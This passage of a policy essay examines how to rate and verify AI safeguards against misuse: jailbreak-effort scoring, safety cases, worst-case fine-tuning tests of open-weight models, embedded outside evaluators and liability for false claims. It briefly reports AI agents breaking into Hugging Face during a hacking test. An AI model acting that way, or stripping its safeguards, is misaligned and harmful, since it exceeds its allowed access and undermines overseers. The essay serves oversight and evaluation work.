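| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

The easiest attack that works determines a product's rating. If that attack scores below 10, the product gets no rating. If it scores at least 10, the product resists attackers of "basic" potential, and if it scores at least 25, the product resists attackers of "high" potential.

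Hosted AI filters would do badly on this scale. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took just over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in the stronger of two systems. If the expert used public information, an ordinary account and an ordinary computer, the attack would score 6, all for skill. An expert's ten-minute attack on the weaker system would also score 6, because attacks that take up to a day get no points for time. To show this 40-fold improvement, a scale for AI filters would have to distinguish minutes from hours.

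Copying is a bigger problem for ratings of this kind. Every burglar has to spend 15 minutes on every TL-15 safe, but only the first person to break an AI safeguard has to do the work if they then publish the method or upload an altered model. Smart card evaluators partly address this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. AI developers could do the same. For most open-weight models, the score for repeating an attack would be the time it takes to download an altered model. The developer of a hosted filter could also state how quickly it expects to block a published method.

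Makers can also design a product to pass the test. This does little harm with safes, because burglars use much the same tools as UL's testers. It matters more for AI models, where an attacker can easily choose training material or a fine-tuning method that the test left out. A rating would therefore need regular revision and an expiry date, so that nobody relies on an old one.

### Safety cases

A rating doesn't show whether the protection is enough. A fifteen-minute rating may be plenty for a jeweller whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes, but too short for one in a remote village. A safety case is meant to connect the measurement to the use through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases, and suggests that AI developers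 could use them to decide whether to release a model and regulators could use them to check compliance. It also predicts that having to write out the argument would expose its weak points.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* condenses them into five steps. First, a developer states what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming its assumptions and the attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people from getting an account and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence, and has outsiders either produce some of it or assess the developer's own evidence. Fourth, it plans regular re-testing, because people keep inventing jailbreaks. Fifth, it explains why all this is sufficient and ideally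 publishes the explanation, with redactions if necessary.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, some of them at the AI Security Institute, works through a hypothetical example. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer in the example hires testers to measure how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. It feeds the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much that effort would deter real attackers and how much risk remains. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks, so that it can strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model before the risk passes a limit set in advance.

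As a simplified example of such a model, suppose that 1,000 people a year would ask an AI model for help with a weapon, and that one in 100 would succeed if it had no safeguards, making ten successes. If the filter took so long to beat that nine in ten people gave up, and those who persisted were no more capable than the rest, one success would remain. The developer could compare that figure with the limit it had set.

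Testers can measure how long it takes to beat the filter, but nobody can measure how many people would try or when they would give up, and the disasters in question are too rare for anyone to correct a bad guess from experience. A safety case can therefore look far more exact than it is. Its defenders can reply that anyone who decides to release an AI model makes the same guesses, usually without writing them down. The institute has put an interactive version of the risk model online, so critics can at least enter their own numbers.

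The developer also writes the safety case, and its wish to release the product can bias what it writes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. The outside company that was supposed to check their work had failed to do so properly. Independent review is the usual remedy for this bias, but it works only if the reviewers actually test the argument.

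OpenAI has come closest to adopting the idea. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced "Safeguards Reports", which an internal group reads before advising the company's leaders on a release. On 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the protections that such a case would have to assess: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model,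 and defences against misuse after public release.

OpenAI's September guidelines mostly deal with models that misbehave during training, whereas Clymer and co-authors studied a hypothetical developer trying to stop customers from misusing a finished product. The form of argument is the same, but a good safety case for a training run wouldn't show how long the filter on a public product will last.

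Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, doubts that outsiders can verify safety cases yet (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove, and that evaluators should first produce much more concrete evidence. Her criticism applies less to filters against misuse, because testers can at least count the forbidden answers they get. It still applies to phrases such as "safe for general use", which Anthropic used when it launched Fable 5, unless the developer says what result would show the phrase was wrong.

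### Judging an open model as if its safeguards were gone

Developers of open-weight models can instead assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and publish what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI then compared the altered models with other companies' open models and with its own closed model o3, which it had placed below its "High"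 danger level in both subjects.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what was already available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model. Three outside expert groups had reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

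OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on the safeguards, so it still holds if someone removes them. Someone could still refute it by getting much more capability out of the model than OpenAI did. The test also encourages better safeguards, because a developer gains nothing from refusals that a free program can remove in minutes. Keeping dangerous text out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, does help if the model really lacks the knowledge.

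No developer can establish the true worst case. OpenAI's researchers had a fixed amount of time and the tools of 2025, while outsiders can work on the weights for years. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised. They also list changes that researchers have seldom tested against tamper-resistant safeguards, such as merging the model with another or compressing it. OpenAI's result is best read as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, and the test needs repeating as methods improve.

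Comparing each new model with existing open models can also allow a large increase in danger over several releases, because each developer can pass the test with a model only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI partly avoided this by also comparing gpt-oss with a closed model that it had rated against a fixed danger level. A standard built on worst-case tests would need a similar fixed limit.

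A fixed limit would eventually keep some capable models from being released as open weights. That would be a loss, because outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow, and small companies can adapt it cheaply. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers, so that the amount of access a developer gives depends on how much safety it has demonstrated. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group whose use the developer can monitor. Staged release can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans, but it doesn't help with misuse that appears only after the full release.

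Such reports remain rare. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that improve their scores. Özcan and colleagues found no shared standard for deciding which models are safe to release openly, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

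### Outside evaluators with a right to publish

An outside check is much less useful if the company can suppress the result. Felten's team had to give up the prize in the SDMI contest to publish its findings. AI companies began to offer outside evaluators better terms in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who saw only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

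On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to work on those terms. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

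METR published its first reports under this arrangement on 5 November. They covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether customers could get past its filters, but they show how the terms work in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore let an outside group publish a partial disagreement with it on an important question.

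Readers could not fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to reveal that it had accepted redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

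That right of disclosure protects readers from being misled, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Companies can fairly object to publishing evidence that would help rivals or attackers. That objection is weaker for a filter's basic test results, because a developer can publish how many hours testers spent, what they were trying to get and how often they succeeded without revealing any jailbreaks.

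OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Later that month the company published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before anyone made the problems public. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

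In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce sets out the terms of a six-week study starting in early December. The study examines the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report. It will also disclose which requests OpenAI refused and send an unredacted version of the report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

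Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

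Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. None could read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seemed able to talk to employees, which she considers important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell clearly short of Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

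A delay before publication can be reasonable, because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed gives attackers time to use it. Software security has faced the same problem for years. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar fixed limit would let AI developers protect their customers but stop them from postponing bad news indefinitely.

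These arrangements mostly cover what models do inside the companies. A developer could extend them to public filters by giving an evaluator the filter's design and letting it publish how long the filter lasted. The UK institute has done part of this work, but its trends report did not name the two systems it compared, so customers could not tell whose safeguards were stronger.

### Legal liability for false assurances

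The standards described so far are voluntary for most developers, but false claims can already get them into legal trouble. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they advertise it. Under its 1984 policy statement, the evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have at least the level of proof the advertisement implies. A developer that advertised a filter by citing 3,000 hours of failed attacks would presumably need to show that those attacks were on the filter it was selling, or at least that the difference didn't matter.

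The FTC has acted against absolute claims about security. In 2010 LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, paid $12 million to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states that it had falsely promised complete protection. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which makes AI-based security scanners, of falsely claiming that the scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

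The FTC's powers are weaker than these cases suggest. It usually can't fine a company for a first false claim, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks a settlement. LifeLock paid another $100 million in 2015 over charges that it had broken its earlier settlement. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money after a first offence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger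 companies.

The law covers only claims about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It could therefore apply to a false claim about a filter against biological weapons, but probably not to one about a filter against sexual images. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the law applied to academic research, it would probably exempt TAR's first abstract, because the researchers believed their tests and corrected the claim when they found the fault. A company would struggle to argue that calling its filter unbreakable was reasonable, given how many filters testers have broken.

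New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's attorney general sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits when the governor signed the bill in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California asks developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

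Penalties on this scale are unlikely to deter large developers. One million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face California's fine. Liability might also make developers say less, since a company that publishes no figures can't be sued for getting them wrong. The state laws partly prevent this by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. A developer that makes a false statement about following its published framework takes a legal risk, but it can still keep the framework vague, which makes it harder for a court to find the statement false.

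An audit has a similar weakness. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. But if the developer promised only to use "appropriate safeguards", a clean audit is almost no evidence of how hard those safeguards are to beat.

### One claim rewritten

In June 2026, US officials reportedly wanted guardrails for Claude Fable 5 "that can't be bypassed". The table restates that phrase as a testable claim. The figures are invented, and a real developer would have to choose its own.

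| Part of the claim | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker | A team of professional testers of AI systems who know how the filter works and may use any AI tools on public sale |
| Access | Ordinary accounts on the version that customers use |
| Budget | 50 hours of work in total |
| Success | One method that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions about hacking |
| Promise | The team has less than a one-in-ten chance of success |
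| Tester | An organisation with no financial interest in the developer, which chooses the questions and can publish the result |
| Result | No success in 1,500 hours, while the filter refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests |
| Expiry | Three months after the test, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the filter |
| If it fails | The developer announces the failure and blocks the method within three days, and limits help with hacking to customers it has vetted until the filter passes a new test |

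The promise follows from the result by the rule of three. If 1,500 hours of attack produce no success, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/1,500, or one success per 500 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 hours is

1 − e^(−50/500) ≈ 0.095

which is just under one in ten. Ten people would have to work full time for about a month to support a promise about little more than one person's working week. The calculation also assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers and learn nothing from one another, which is why the claim names the attacker and expires after three months.

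If one team got through in 50 hours, the developer would have to make the promised repairs. That wouldn't prove the promise false, since the developer allowed for nearly a one-in-ten chance of it happening. If two teams working separately both got through, the promise would be very hard to defend, because the chance of that would be less than one in 100.

The developer of an open-weight model could use most of the same table, with fine-tuning steps and computing costs in place of hours. It could not honestly fill in the last row, because it can't block a method or restrict customers once people have the weights. It could instead publish what the testers got the model to do after removing the safeguards, and do so before release, while it can still keep the weights private.
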